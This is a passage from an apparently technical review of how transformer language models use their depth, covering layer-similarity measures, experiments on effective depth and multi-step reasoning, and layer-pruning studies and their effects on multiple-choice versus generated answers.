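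Much of this ratio arises because there are far more distant pairs of layers than neighbouring ones. A 36-layer network has 595 distant pairs and 35 neighbouring pairs. With equal, unrelated updates, 87 of the distant pairs and 32 of the neighbouring pairs would reach a CKA of 0.8, a ratio of 2.7. The lowest and highest ratios in the study both came from 36-layer models. Qwen3-4B had the lowest, with 114 distant pairs and 32 neighbouring pairs reaching the threshold, and SmolLM3-3B had the highest, with 555 distant pairs. The accumulation of equal, unrelated updates explains most of the ratio for Qwen3-4B but not for SmolLM3-3B.

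Layers can produce highly similar states without being equivalent. Usama and Jung grouped similar layers, kept one from each group, and briefly trained the reduced model to help it recover. In Llama-3.1-8B, the result depended heavily on which layer they kept. Keeping the one with the highest Block Influence gave a perplexity of 35, while keeping the one most similar to the rest of its group gave 450. Their method still beat deletion by Block Influence alone on twelve of thirteen models at half the original depth, so the grouping was useful.

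CKA and cosine similarity also give different results for which models have widespread similarity between layers. Using CKA, Usama and Jung found that 81% of distant layer pairs were highly similar in Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 22% in Qwen3-8B. Yun and colleagues used cosine similarity and found the reverse, with similarity concentrated among nearby layers in Llama and spread more widely in Qwen. Their scores correspond to an average cosine of 0.45 over all layer pairs in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.62 in Qwen3-8B. The average would be about 0.67 if the layers' updates were equal in size and unrelated in direction, so neither figure is evidence of extra redundancy.

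Usama and Jung averaged each text's states into one vector and subtracted the mean over texts, while Yun and colleagues compared the states of individual tokens without subtracting a mean. Either difference could explain the reversal.

### What the tests allow one to conclude

A low Block Influence shows that a layer hardly changes the direction of the residual stream on the texts used. If two layers have a high CKA, they represent those texts in similar ways, but this suggests unusual overlap only if the CKA is higher than the stream's accumulation of layer outputs would produce by itself. Neither measure is enough to show that a layer can be removed. Deleting the layer and testing the model can show this, but only for the task tested and with the other layers still in place.

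A low replacement distance shows that one layer can stand in for another with little effect on the predictions, while a low interchange distance shows only that the order of the two layers matters little. Neither test is wrong when they identify different layers whose removal harms the model equally little, as in Llama-3.1-8B.

A better comparison would apply every measure to the same models, tokens and texts. Scoring deletions by both perplexity and accuracy on the same questions would separate the effect of the objective from that of the data. Ranking the layers on two separate halves of the test would show how closely any measure could be expected to match the result. Researchers could also check whether interchange detects more than weak layers by comparing pairs of layers whose updates are equally large but whose interchange distances differ. If pruning the pairs with lower distances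 still reduced performance less, interchange would be measuring something that update size does not.

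## Do later layers build on earlier ones or only refine the prediction?

Extra layers could let a network carry out longer calculations, with each step using the result of the one before. Or they could do what a shallower network does in more and smaller steps, which would help explain why so many late layers can be removed. Csordás and colleagues argue for the second possibility, mostly from experiments on Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers. Studies of multi-step questions partly contradict them, and some of Csordás and colleagues' own results fit both possibilities.

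### The two halves of Llama 3.1 70B

The layers' relative updates dropped sharply around mid-depth on the same ten GSM8K problems that the main experiments use. The drop was largest in the attention sublayers. Weight decay may contribute by discouraging the larger weights that late layers would need to keep their influence. The updates' cosine with the residual stream is mostly negative through much of the first half and turns positive at the middle. If a negative cosine means erasing what is in the stream and a positive one means strengthening it, the second half makes small changes that reinforce what is already there.

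Csordás and colleagues found that skipping a layer in the first half of the network changed the updates of later layers considerably, while skipping one in the second half changed them little. Yet the second-half layers mattered about as much as the others for predicting the current token. When a second-half layer was skipped only at earlier tokens, the updates at later tokens hardly changed, except in a few layers at the very top. The researchers infer that each second-half layer separately adjusts the current prediction rather than computing intermediate results for other layers to reuse.

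The logit lens supports this reading. From about the middle of the network, its predictions move steadily towards the model's final ones, and its five most likely tokens increasingly overlap with the final five. The prediction thus starts to form at the depth where layers stop affecting later tokens. This fits the stages that Lad and colleagues call prediction ensembling and residual sharpening.

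The 8B and 405B versions of Llama 3.1 gave similar results, as did an instruction-tuned 70B model. The contrast between the halves was weaker in Qwen 3 8B and 14B. Qwen 3 32B was an exception. It used all its layers, but its early layers contributed less than its late ones and barely used one another's outputs from previous tokens. It began to combine information across tokens at about layer 40, and a single layer moved most of that information. The division into two halves is therefore common in these models, but a Pre-LN transformer can use its layers differently.

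### Harder problems and deeper models

Some questions take more than one step to answer, such as naming the capital of the country where an author was born. A model that works step by step must find the country before it can look up the capital, so the second lookup has to happen in a later layer. Each additional step, or hop, should make late layers more important and raise the depth score.

Csordás and colleagues calculated the score on 20 random examples for each difficulty level of MATH and for each number of hops in MQuAKE, a set of factual questions with up to four hops. The score did not rise with difficulty or number of hops in two Llama models or three Qwen 3 models.

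Another experiment examined single questions by replacing one token's state with an uninformative average. In a sum such as 5 + 7 + 3 + 2, a model that added from left to right would need the 2 until a later layer than the 5. In the arithmetic problem tested on Llama 3.1 8B, all the numbers mattered until about the middle layer and then stopped mattering at the same point. The result for a two-hop question was less clear, but the second half of the layers again hardly used the question's tokens. The Qwen 3 models used the tokens until later layers, but they didn't use the tokens for later steps any longer than those for earlier steps.

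The last test trained 1,344 linear maps between the layers of Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which has 28, and those of Qwen 2.5 14B, which has 48. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, so layer 14 of the small model corresponded roughly to layer 24 of the large one. If the larger model had done the smaller one's work in its first 28 layers and something new in the other 20, layers with the same number would have matched and the last 20 would have been hard to predict. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the larger model does the same computation in smaller steps. Inverse depth scaling, in which each layer rotates the residual stream less in deeper models, suggests the same.

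Deeper models tend to perform better. Across 132 base models on a public leaderboard, depth significantly predicted the score even after controlling for the widths of the residual stream and the MLPs. If deeper models only take smaller steps, either those steps must still improve performance or deeper models must differ in other ways that help, such as their training data.

### Effective depth in Qwen 2.5

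Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, extended these tests to twelve models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They define effective depth in three ways: the layer where the cosine between update and stream turns from negative to positive, where the logit lens's KL divergence from the final prediction falls below half its maximum, and where the overlap in the top five tokens first exceeds 0.3. They tested the models on commonsense sentence completion (HellaSwag), school mathematics (GSM8K) and a high-school mathematics contest (AIME24). The table gives effective depth as a fraction of all layers, averaged over the models.

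| Definition | HellaSwag | GSM8K | AIME24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine turns positive | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| KL divergence halves | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Top-five overlap exceeds 0.3 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The middle row leaves out one 1.5B model, for which the KL criterion gave layer 2 of 28 on GSM8K and layer 25 on AIME24. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures, especially the lens-based ones, are somewhat unstable.

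They conclude that models don't use more depth for harder problems, and the averages change very little. The individual results support this less clearly. By the cosine definition, seven of the twelve models had a greater effective depth on AIME24 than on HellaSwag, and none had a smaller one. But effective depth didn't consistently rise from GSM8K to the harder AIME24, so the increase may reflect the difference between ordinary language and mathematics rather than difficulty.

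Model size made little difference to the fraction. By the cosine definition, the turn came on average at layer 18 of 28 in the 1.5B models and layer 45 of 64 in the 32B models, so the larger models had more layers both before and after it. Reasoning models trained on the long written solutions of DeepSeek-R1 had about the same effective depth as the models they started from. Hu and colleagues suggest that reasoning models do better because they write more tokens, and so make more passes through the network, not because each pass does more.

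The definitions in the table also give different starting points for refinement. In a 48-layer model, refinement would begin near layer 31 by the cosine definition and near layer 44 by the overlap definition. The layers in between are usually interpreted as strengthening what is in the residual stream, but the model's likely answers are still changing a good deal there.

### What these results leave open

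The skipping experiments show that second-half layers depend little on one another, but these layers may still use results from the first half. Suppose early layers find the author's country and a late layer looks up its capital. If this is the last step, no later layer or token depends on the result. Skipping the late layer would then ruin the answer but leave other updates unchanged, as in Llama 3.1 70B, even though the layer had built on earlier work and computed something new.

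Later layers' weak effect on later tokens is partly inevitable, because a layer can influence those tokens only through the attention sublayers above it. In an 80-layer model, layer 70 has only ten layers above it. This can't explain a sharp change at the middle, where about 40 layers remain.

The logit lens has a similar limitation. Its prediction moves towards the final one whether layers are refining an existing answer or still computing it. Telling these cases apart requires knowing whether the state at mid-depth already contains the right answer, perhaps in a form that the lens can't decode.

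A linear map from the small model's states to the large model's can have a low error and still miss the computation in question. If the large model's state is (10, 1), and the small model's state predicts the first coordinate perfectly and the second not at all, the relative error is only about 0.1, even if the second coordinate decides the answer. Two networks that both begin with word-level features and end with a prediction should also match at equal relative depth, whether or not the deeper one does extra computation in between. Csordás and colleagues note that the comparison uses only one pair of models.

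Taking the maximum effect over tokens and prompts makes the test for independence stricter, because if even the largest effect in a sample is small, no token in that sample depended strongly on the skipped layer. But ten problems of one kind may not contain the rare deep calculations that the maximum was meant to catch. The maximum also makes the depth score noisy, since each score is based on only 20 examples.

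The researchers' own fine-tuning experiment shows how the maximum can mislead. After they trained Llama 3.2 3B on arithmetic, late layers seemed to have a much larger effect. But on individual problems, the increase was limited to the last one or two tokens before the answer, and the model still used the numbers in parallel.

A flat depth score is also weak evidence because the score rises only when the work moves later on average, not when it spreads equally to earlier and later layers. Suppose an easy question uses layers 10 to 20 equally and a hard one uses layers 5 to 25 equally. The hard question uses 21 layers rather than 11, but both have a depth score of 15.

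### Intermediate results inside one forward pass

Some models compute an intermediate result before the answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Anthropic's production model Claude 3.5 Haiku using attribution graphs, which trace how internal features influence one another and the output. When the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, they found an internal step representing Texas on the way to the answer, Austin. They could also manipulate this step, which is better evidence than a probe's reading.

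*Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) reports a similar order in puzzles that never state the link between two items.

The prompts in this 2025 study pair places with capitals, such as Lausanne with Bern, without naming the country that connects them. The evidence suggests that a small set of attention heads first forms a representation of the country, which the model then uses to find the capital.

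Both results contradict the strong claim that models never break a problem into parts within a single pass. They are compatible with the weaker claim that the second half of the network mostly refines the prediction, since two steps could easily fit into the first half of a large model. *Circuit Tracing* also explains that attribution graphs describe a "replacement model", in which more interpretable components approximate the original MLPs. A graph may therefore miss or distort some of what the original model does.

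Questions with more hops don't always follow this order. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined MQuAKE questions for which GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B correctly answered both the full question and every single-hop question within it. They inserted a hidden state from the question into a different prompt and checked which entity the model named when it continued the text. The table gives the average earliest layer from which Llama 3 8B named each entity. The subject is the entity named in the question.

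| Hops | First intermediate entity, read at the subject | Final answer, read at the last token |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6 | 10.1 |
| 3 | 4.1 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 5.6 | 4.2 |

With two hops, the intermediate entity appears well before the answer, as step-by-step reasoning requires, but with four hops the answer appears first. Liu, Liu and colleagues propose that early MLPs recall many loosely associated facts at once and that later attention sublayers extract the relevant one. Readings from early layers are noisy and can match an entity by chance, but the four-hop result for Llama held after two kinds of filtering.

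If models can answer by association, more hops need not require more layers, and MQuAKE is a poor test of whether depth grows with the length of a calculation. Many of its questions are also too hard. For Llama 3 8B, the four-hop questions included 275 of these fully correct cases and 565 that the model got wrong. The depth score on a random sample of such questions may partly reflect calculations the model failed to perform.

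### Stories with a known number of steps

*Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) uses a more controlled test, built from short stories that each state a chain of family relations. For example, Michael has a son called John, and John has a sister named Elizabeth, so Elizabeth is Michael's daughter. The chains have 2 to 10 hops, with 100 stories for each length. The answer is always a single token, which matters because a model that writes out a solution can spread its steps over many tokens, each of which may need little depth even when the whole problem is hard.

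In pretrained models of up to 14 billion parameters, the logit lens began to show family relations about two-thirds of the way through the network. In most of the smaller models, accuracy started to rise at the same layer for every chain length. In several of the larger ones, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, it rose several layers earlier for short chains than for long ones. Late layers in these models therefore do more than refine an answer that was already readable at the midpoint.

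A second test changed one relation in a story so that the model's answer changed, then restored the original state of one token at one depth. If this brings back the original answer, that state still carries the information needed for that answer. In longer stories, information moved out of the changed word at earlier layers, an earlier start that the depth score can miss. On average, it also reached the last token earlier, though the earlier arrival disappeared in stories with more varied relations. Curth and colleagues interpret the pattern as more layers taking part in combining information.

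The evidence was clearer after fine-tuning on the task. In GPT-2 and Pythia models with all weights updated, accuracy on longer chains rose at later layers, especially in the larger models. But these models lost their general language ability and did worse on chains of 11 to 15 hops than on the lengths they had trained on. Models with small updates to the attention weights alone kept their language ability and handled the longer chains. The lens showed little sign that these models used more depth for harder stories, but the restoration test showed that they did, so the answer again depended on the measure.

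### Longer tasks for agents

In *Do Agents Think Deeper?*, Cui and Luo (2026) applied the skipping tests to models that work through research, programming and data tasks over several turns. In the first turn, the middle and late layers had little effect on later tokens. By the fourth turn, dependence between layers had spread through most of the network. Cui and Luo take this as evidence that models use more depth as planning becomes more complex.

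Length could produce the same result, because each turn adds to the text and the measure is again a maximum over positions. If each token independently has a 1% chance of showing a strong effect, the maximum will be high in 63% of 100-token texts and over 99% of 500-token texts. Cui and Luo checked that the pattern held on separate sets of tasks and when one model read text that another had written, but they don't report comparing early and late turns at equal length. Padding the first turn with irrelevant text would be a simple control.

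### Training and shared layers

An ordinary transformer can't reuse in layer 30 an operation that it has learned only in layer 10, because each layer has its own weights. A Universal Transformer applies the same layers repeatedly, so an operation it has learned is available at every repetition. MoEUT is a Universal Transformer with mixture-of-experts layers. Csordás and colleagues trained 244-million-parameter MoEUT and standard transformer models from scratch on arithmetic problems. Some models were trained to predict both the question and the answer, as language models normally are, while others were trained to predict only the answer.

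In the erasure test on four problems, the standard model that had to predict the question left much of its second half unused, as the large language models did. Without that requirement, it used more layers. MoEUT used more of its depth than the standard model in both cases. In all the models trained from scratch, later steps of a calculation tended to use later layers. The training objective and the ability to reuse layers both seem to affect how much of its depth a model uses, but a visual comparison on four problems is weak evidence.

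Greater depth use did not always bring better results. On longer multiplication and division problems than those in training, accuracy was as follows.

| Model | Learned to predict question and answer | Learned to predict the answer only |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 41% | 48% |
| MoEUT | 36% | 63% |

MoEUT did best when it learned only from answers, but worst when it also had to predict questions, even though it still used more depth than the standard model. *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026) reports that another transformer with shared layers moved gradually along a chain of facts, developing a representation of the next entity while that of the current one was still present. A model can therefore use depth for successive steps without completing exactly one step per repetition of its layers.

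Another intervention suggests that ordinary models leave some useful computation from later layers unused. Ye, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Write Back the Δ*, took the change in the stream between an earlier and a later layer and added a scaled copy of it back at the earlier one. In Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers, adding back the change between layers 13 and 26 lowered perplexity from 25.6 to 24.0. Adding the earlier state instead brought no improvement, so the gain came from what the intervening layers had computed. When a trained component chose which changes to add back, accuracy on multi-hop tasks rose by an average of 4.7 points.

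Those changes include work from both halves of the network, so they aren't evidence about the second half alone, but they do show that earlier layers can use later results when there is a route back to them. The CoLa method in *Skip a Layer or Loop it?* (2025) skips or repeats layers separately for each input, and it used early, middle and late layers more evenly on harder problems. This shows which arrangements of layers can solve a problem, but the unaltered model may not use its layers in the same way.

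### An experiment that could decide

A better test would use questions that take a known number of steps, have a one-token answer and can't be guessed by association, such as questions that require following random links from one symbol to another. The texts should all have the same length, and the analysis should include only questions that the model answers correctly. The number of steps should also vary widely, because a network can combine steps in pairs, so four steps may take only two rounds of computation and sixteen only four. Comparing two steps with four might reveal almost nothing.

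For each question, researchers could replace an intermediate result with the one from a matched question, one depth at a time, and check whether the answer changes to the one that follows from the new result. If late layers build on earlier ones, the last depth at which the swap changes the answer this way should be later when more steps remain, and past the network's midpoint for long questions. If late layers only refine the prediction, that depth should stay in the first half of the network regardless of the number of steps.

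To test whether extra layers only spread out the same computation, one could train models with 16, 32 and 64 layers and equal numbers of parameters on the same questions. If they do only that, all three models should start to fail on questions that need about the same number of steps. If the deeper models can solve questions with more steps, and their answers depend on intermediate results that no map can recover from the shallower models, the extra layers are computing something new.

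## What models lose when layers are removed

Researchers prune, or permanently remove, layers to make a model smaller and faster. Two studies from 2024 suggested that language models could lose a quarter or even half of their layers and keep most of their abilities. Later studies confirmed that multiple-choice scores often change little, but found much larger losses when a model has to write out a solution.

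### The 2024 results

Men and colleagues ranked layers by Block Influence, measured on text from books, and deleted the lowest-scoring quarter. Llama2-13B lost 10 of its 40 layers. Its MMLU score fell from 55.0 to 54.7 in their main results, although their introduction gives the pruned model's score as 52.2. The model kept 92% of its original average score across thirteen benchmarks, and three other models kept 85–87%.

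Gromov and colleagues chose a run of neighbouring layers by angular distance and deleted it. They then "healed" the model by freezing its own weights and training small added matrices on 164 or 328 million tokens of web text. MMLU accuracy stayed nearly flat up to a threshold and then dropped to chance. The threshold was 45–55% of layers removed in Llama 2 models, about 35% in Mistral 7B, 25% in Phi-2 and 20% in Qwen.

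A simpler rule, which keeps the last layer and deletes backwards from the second-to-last, did almost as well after healing, a brief period of training that follows the deletion. Without healing, this rule quickly ruined the model. Gromov and colleagues infer that healing repairs the mismatch where the layers were removed and does not teach the model new knowledge.

Healing improved next-token prediction far more than it improved MMLU scores. The healed models' prediction loss rose slowly and steadily as more layers were removed, with no jump at the point where MMLU collapsed. Men and colleagues also replaced the deleted layers of a pruned Llama2-7B with small MLPs and retrained the model, which recovered about 30% of the lost average score. On XSum, a benchmark of one-sentence news summaries, pruning had cut the score from 19.4 to 0.7, and retraining raised it only to 4.9.

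### Why multiple-choice scores held up

In most multiple-choice tests, researchers calculate the probability the model assigns to each option and count the most probable as its choice, instead of having it write an answer. Suppose there are two options and the right one's logit is higher by 2, which gives it a probability of 88%. If pruning cuts the gap to 0.5, the probability falls to 62%, but the model's choice is still scored as correct. If the model had to sample that answer as part of a longer text, it would now be wrong 38% of the time instead of 12%.

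Removing layers can sharply raise a model's perplexity without lowering its benchmark accuracy. When Men and colleagues deleted 9 of the 32 layers from a compressed copy of Llama2-7B, perplexity rose from 8 to 41, while MMLU accuracy barely changed, from 43.2% to 43.4%.

Averages of retained scores also overstate how much ability pruned models keep, because models can get some answers right by guessing. Llama2-7B's score on HellaSwag fell from 71.3% to 53.0% after pruning. HellaSwag has four options per question, so guessing scores about 25%. The pruned model therefore kept 74% of the original score but only 61% of the original margin over guessing. On two of the thirteen benchmarks, the intact model scored no better than chance, so the pruned model could match it by guessing.

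Gromov and colleagues considered whether the deeper layers are needed for reasoning or for producing many tokens before an answer. In Llama-2-70B, any amount of pruning reduced accuracy on GSM8K and HellaSwag. HellaSwag is multiple-choice, so answer length can't explain the decline there. MMLU accuracy remained flat even when the model had to write out its reasoning first. Gromov and colleagues therefore favoured the reasoning explanation.

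The MMLU result is weaker evidence than it seems. The intact model scored about 69% when it answered directly and 43% when it reasoned first, so its correct answers did not depend on the written reasoning, and errors in that reasoning may do little harm.

In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of the scoring method more directly. They deleted one layer at a time from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and tested both models on MMLU in two ways. When they compared the likelihoods of the answer options, only deleting the earliest layers did much harm. When the models had to generate their answers, deleting middle and late layers also caused substantial losses. Because the questions were the same, these additional losses cannot be explained simply by the deleted layers holding knowledge that the other layers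 lacked.

However, part of the extra loss may be unrelated to reasoning. A model that generates its answer must also follow the instructions, state the answer in a form the scoring program recognises, and stop. Middle and late layers could matter for any of these.

### What retraining recovers

In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) tested how much of the loss researchers can repair with a single graphics processor. They removed about a quarter of the layers from four models, then trained each pruned model on answers its intact version had generated for a general set of prompts. This worked better than training on the answers supplied with the prompts.

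The table shows the share of its original score that each model kept after layers chosen using Block Influence were removed. The generation average covers GSM8K, XSum and two tests of writing short programs.

| Model | Multiple-choice average | Generation average | GSM8K | XSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90.3% | 63.4% | 75.8% | 75.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 85.9% | 45.5% | 25.9% | 87.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 82.1% | 42.1% | 39.5% | 6.6% |
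| Qwen2.5-7B | 80.5% | 46.8% | 32.9% | 86.1% |

The multiple-choice scores include correct guesses. Llama kept about 84% of its average margin over guessing, compared with 90% before this correction, so the gap with generation is smaller but remains. In the table, Mistral kept far more of its mathematical ability than of its ability to summarise, so the results don't divide simply into reasoning and other tasks. Llama2-7B also lost almost all of its ability to summarise in the 2024 study.

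Shrestha and colleagues then retrained all the weights of three pruned models on solutions to GSM8K training problems, which should have made recovery easier. Accuracy on the GSM8K test rose from 0.9% to 51.5% in Llama, compared with 79.3% for the intact model. Qwen rose from 2.1% to 65.2%, compared with 89.4% intact, and Mistral reached only 11.3%, compared with 46.1% intact.

These figures are not upper limits. The general training behind the table had already brought Llama to about 60% on GSM8K, a higher score than it reached after training on GSM8K itself. Reinforcement learning on GSM8K later raised a pruned Mistral to 28.5%, although accuracy fell sharply when that training ran too long. The best recovery method is evidently still unknown, and Shrestha and colleagues do not claim that full recovery is impossible.

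Even with much longer training, it remains unclear whether models can recover what they lose. Minitron, a public version of Llama 3.1 8B with half its layers removed, was trained on about 94 billion tokens to imitate the original. After further training by Shrestha and colleagues, it scored 23.9% on GSM8K, about half the original's score. Minitron's developers reported better results after several more stages of training. They also removed twice as large a share of the layers as the other experiments did.

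Mild pruning harms performance less. With two layers removed, the Qwen and Llama models kept about 85–90% of their generation scores and ran 10–15% faster. Removing a quarter of the layers made them about 30% faster.

### Long solutions are more fragile

In *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) removed one to three layers from Qwen3-8B and s1.1-7B, two reasoning models that write thousands of tokens before they answer. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on MMLU declined gradually, but its accuracy on the 30 problems of AIME24 dropped with one layer removed and approached zero with about a tenth of the layers removed.

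Intact reasoning models usually do better when they can write more. Wang, Lyu and colleagues tested models with layers removed, limiting their reasoning to between 512 and 8,192 tokens and averaging the results over three ways of choosing which layers to remove. With one layer missing, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on AIME24 rose from 35% at the smallest limit to 45% at the largest. With two missing, it rose only from 8% to 15%.

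Many of the failed solutions repeated the same text over and over. The researchers counted a solution as looping if the same 30-token sequence appeared in it at least ten times. The intact Qwen3-8B looped in 10% of its solutions. This share rose to 40% when they removed the layer with the lowest Block Influence, and to 100% when they removed the two layers with the lowest scores.

Loops are a symptom of the damage and explain only part of the lost accuracy. Fine-tuning almost eliminated them without restoring the original accuracy. Merging neighbouring layers of Qwen3-8B instead of deleting them also damaged the model's reasoning, but its solutions looped no more often than before. Penalising repeated tokens lowered accuracy further, perhaps because correct mathematics repeats many symbols.

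Recovery also depended on which layers were missing. After fine-tuning with small added matrices, Qwen3-8B solved up to 57% of the AIME24 problems without layers 33 and 34, but only up to 20% without layers 17 and 20. Each figure is the best result from five training settings, chosen on the same 30 problems, so both are probably too high. Still, the difference suggests that some pairs of layers may be harder to do without than others.

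### How small errors add up

Men and colleagues suspected that generation suffers more because errors accumulate. Suppose that a solution has n steps, every step must be right, and each goes wrong independently with probability e. The chance of a correct solution is then

(1 − e)ⁿ.

The following table uses invented error rates of 0.1% for an intact model and 1% for a pruned one.

| Steps in the solution | Intact model correct | Pruned model correct |
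|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 99.0% |
| 10 | 99.0% | 90.4% |
| 100 | 90.5% | 36.6% |
| 500 | 60.6% | 0.7% |

The pruned model makes the same kinds of mistake as the intact model, but ten times as often. A one-step test would show almost no difference between them, while a 500-step test would make it look as if pruning had destroyed the ability to reason.

Long solutions can be more or less reliable than this calculation implies. A model can correct a mistake, but a mistake can also cause others or start a loop. Wang, Lyu and colleagues used another language model to count how often s1.1-7B checked its work on AIME24. The average fell from 2.2 checks per problem to 0.9 after they removed one layer, chosen by Block Influence. Fine-tuning raised it to 2.3, but accuracy did not recover as fully, so the model's checks may have become less reliable.

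Pruning also damages single steps, so accumulation can't be the whole explanation. Shrestha and colleagues gave models 200 sums such as "(7 + 5) − 6", each with a one-digit answer, and checked only whether the correct digit was the most likely next token. Removing a quarter of the layers lowered average accuracy across three models to 29%. Accuracy was about 60% for the intact Llama model, about 50% for the pruned and retrained version, and only 13% for Minitron.

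The same kind of mistake appears inside longer solutions. One pruned model set up a problem about chickens correctly but then calculated 32 × 6 as 364. Others wrote programs with mismatched brackets. Both explanations therefore apply, because pruning makes individual steps less reliable and longer solutions have more steps that can go wrong.

### Where the important layers lie

The layers that matter most for reasoning differ between models, so the idea that knowledge sits in early layers and reasoning in late ones does not hold across them. When Song and colleagues deleted single layers from Qwen3-8B, GSM8K accuracy fell most at layers 6, 23 and 35, by more than 50 percentage points in the worst cases. In Llama-3.1-8B, the early and middle layers mattered most for the same test. A version of Llama trained on the outputs of DeepSeek's reasoning model depended on much the same layers, though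 removing late ones reduced its accuracy slightly less.

Disabling a single attention head in layer 35, the last layer of Qwen3-8B, lowered GSM8K accuracy by about 60 points for certain heads. Song and colleagues call these "reasoning heads". However, the last layer writes directly to the final state, so a fault there could spoil the output even if all the reasoning happened earlier. Men and colleagues similarly interpret the last MLP of Llama2-7B as part of the output step. Removing that MLP raised perplexity from 7.6 to 12.4, while removing the last attention sublayer hardly changed it.

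Vision transformers also tolerate deletion, but in different places. Viespoli and Nanni (2026), in *Retraining-Free Depth Pruning of Vision Transformers*, removed 20% of the blocks from DINOv2, a 40-block image model, without retraining. The pruned model lost less than 1% of its accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 object classes, and processed images 24% faster. Work on language models has usually found attention sublayers easier to remove than MLP sublayers. In the vision models, which of the two was easier to remove varied by architecture, and in DINOv2, removing whole blocks did less harm than removing separate sublayers.

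In the 3D reconstruction models that Zhang and colleagues studied, the removable layers formed a wide early region and a narrower late one, whereas in language models they tend to be in the middle and later layers. This difference is partly due to how the layers were counted. The researchers deleted layers only from the part of each network that combines several views, which comes after a complete image encoder, so its "early" layers are well into the network as a whole.

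These models also needed less correction after deletion. Zhang and colleagues fitted linear maps on 100 scenes to correct the states after each deleted run of layers. Accuracy stayed close to that of the intact models with up to 44% of the view-combining layers removed. The models output detailed positions and shapes, so tolerance of deletion isn't limited to tests with a few fixed options. But each model produces its output in one pass, without taking its own mistakes as the next input.

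### A difference that came from blank spaces

Comparing two kinds of text can make layers look specialised when they are not. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Token Asymmetry Can Masquerade as Depth Specialization*, compared solutions from GSM8K with articles from Wikipedia. They disturbed either the first or the last third of a model's layers by moving each state 20% of the way towards an average state. They then measured how far the accuracy of token prediction fell, and combined the four results:

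interaction = (early damage on maths − early damage on Wikipedia) − (late damage on maths − late damage on Wikipedia).

A positive value seems to mean that early layers are specialised for mathematics, and the value was positive in all five models tested. For three of these models, Li and colleagues then separated the results by the type of token being predicted. The table gives the interaction in percentage points.

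| Tokens to predict | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +2.5 | +4.3 | +4.2 |
| Whitespace only | +51.8 | +82.2 | +71.6 |
| All except whitespace | −2.5 | −3.3 | −1.3 |

In all three models, disturbing the late layers harmed predictions less in the mathematics than in the articles when whitespace was counted, but more when it was excluded. Whitespace makes up 8–10% of the tokens to predict in the mathematics but less than 3% in the articles, partly because the tokenisers treat the space before a number as a separate token. Disturbing the late layers made the models predict a space at 70–91% of positions in the mathematics, whatever the right token was. This raised their accuracy on whitespace there from about 2% to 79–95%, and these accidentally correct predictions made the late layers seem less important for mathematics.

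Giving both texts the same mixture of token types is a less drastic correction than leaving out whitespace. With the Wikipedia mixture, the interaction turned negative in Qwen and Llama but stayed slightly positive in Gemma. Whitespace still made up 2.7% of that mixture, and in Gemma the effect on it was large enough to outweigh the effect on all other tokens.

The main experiment tested predictions of the token three places ahead instead of the next one, and it disturbed layers without deleting them. The distortion may be much smaller in an ordinary deletion test. It does not affect the GSM8K scores in pruning studies, which depend on whether the final answer is right. It matters most when researchers compare layers by average token accuracy on different texts, and the same risk applies to perplexity.

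Li and colleagues found a second source of bias in a smaller effect on the next token. A model can lose accuracy only on tokens it would otherwise have predicted correctly. If it already predicts more of the words in one text, a disturbance can spoil more correct predictions there, even if the layers process both texts in the same way.

### What would show that a layer is specialised for a task

If removing a layer greatly reduces GSM8K accuracy, the model needs that layer for GSM8K, but the layer may not do arithmetic, since the model must also read the question, stay on topic and write a number. To test for arithmetic, one could pair each calculation with a question in the same form that needs no calculation. For example, one prompt could ask for the value of (7 + 5) − 6 and the other for the last digit in that expression. Both answers are the single token "6", so answer length, scoring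 and token type can't explain a difference in accuracy.

Suppose that deleting layer 15 lowers accuracy on sums from 90% to 40% but leaves accuracy on copying at 90%. Copying might survive any damage because it is easier. Finding another layer whose deletion harms copying but not sums would rule this out. The pattern should also hold for new numbers and different wording, and deleting other layers with equally large updates should not produce it.

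Brief retraining can help explain why deleting layer 15 reduced accuracy on arithmetic, but the interpretation depends on the training data. If accuracy returns after training on ordinary text without sums, the deletion probably caused errors by giving later layers unfamiliar input. If it returns only after training on arithmetic, other layers may have learned to do what layer 15 did.

Replacing a layer's update with its update from a different sum could show what the layer contributes, which deleting it can't. For example, if layer 15 calculates 7 + 5, inserting its update from a prompt with 7 + 6 should raise the answer by exactly one. If the answer merely became wrong, that would show that the model needs the layer, but not that the layer does the addition.

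## Is the redundancy present before training or learned?

An untrained transformer has the same layers, skip connections and normalisation as a trained one, but its weights are random. Comparing the two shows which kinds of redundancy the design produces without training. Researchers can also track how redundancy changes during training, because the developers of several model families have published checkpoints, or copies of the weights saved along the way.

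If redundancy comes from the design, an untrained network should have about as much of it as a trained one, and the amount should hardly change during training. If networks learn it, it should be absent at first and then grow. Training could also remove redundancy that the design provides, or replace one cause of redundancy with another without changing the total. A measure that stays flat throughout training is therefore only weak evidence that nothing was learned.

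Some tests of redundancy are not very informative for untrained networks. An untrained network's accuracy is already at chance, so deleting a layer can't lower it, and every layer appears removable. Swapping two layers also has little visible effect if the model gives all tokens nearly the same probability before and after. Comparing states still works, so most of the evidence about untrained networks concerns redundancy in the sense of similar states.

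### Attention sublayers that barely change the stream

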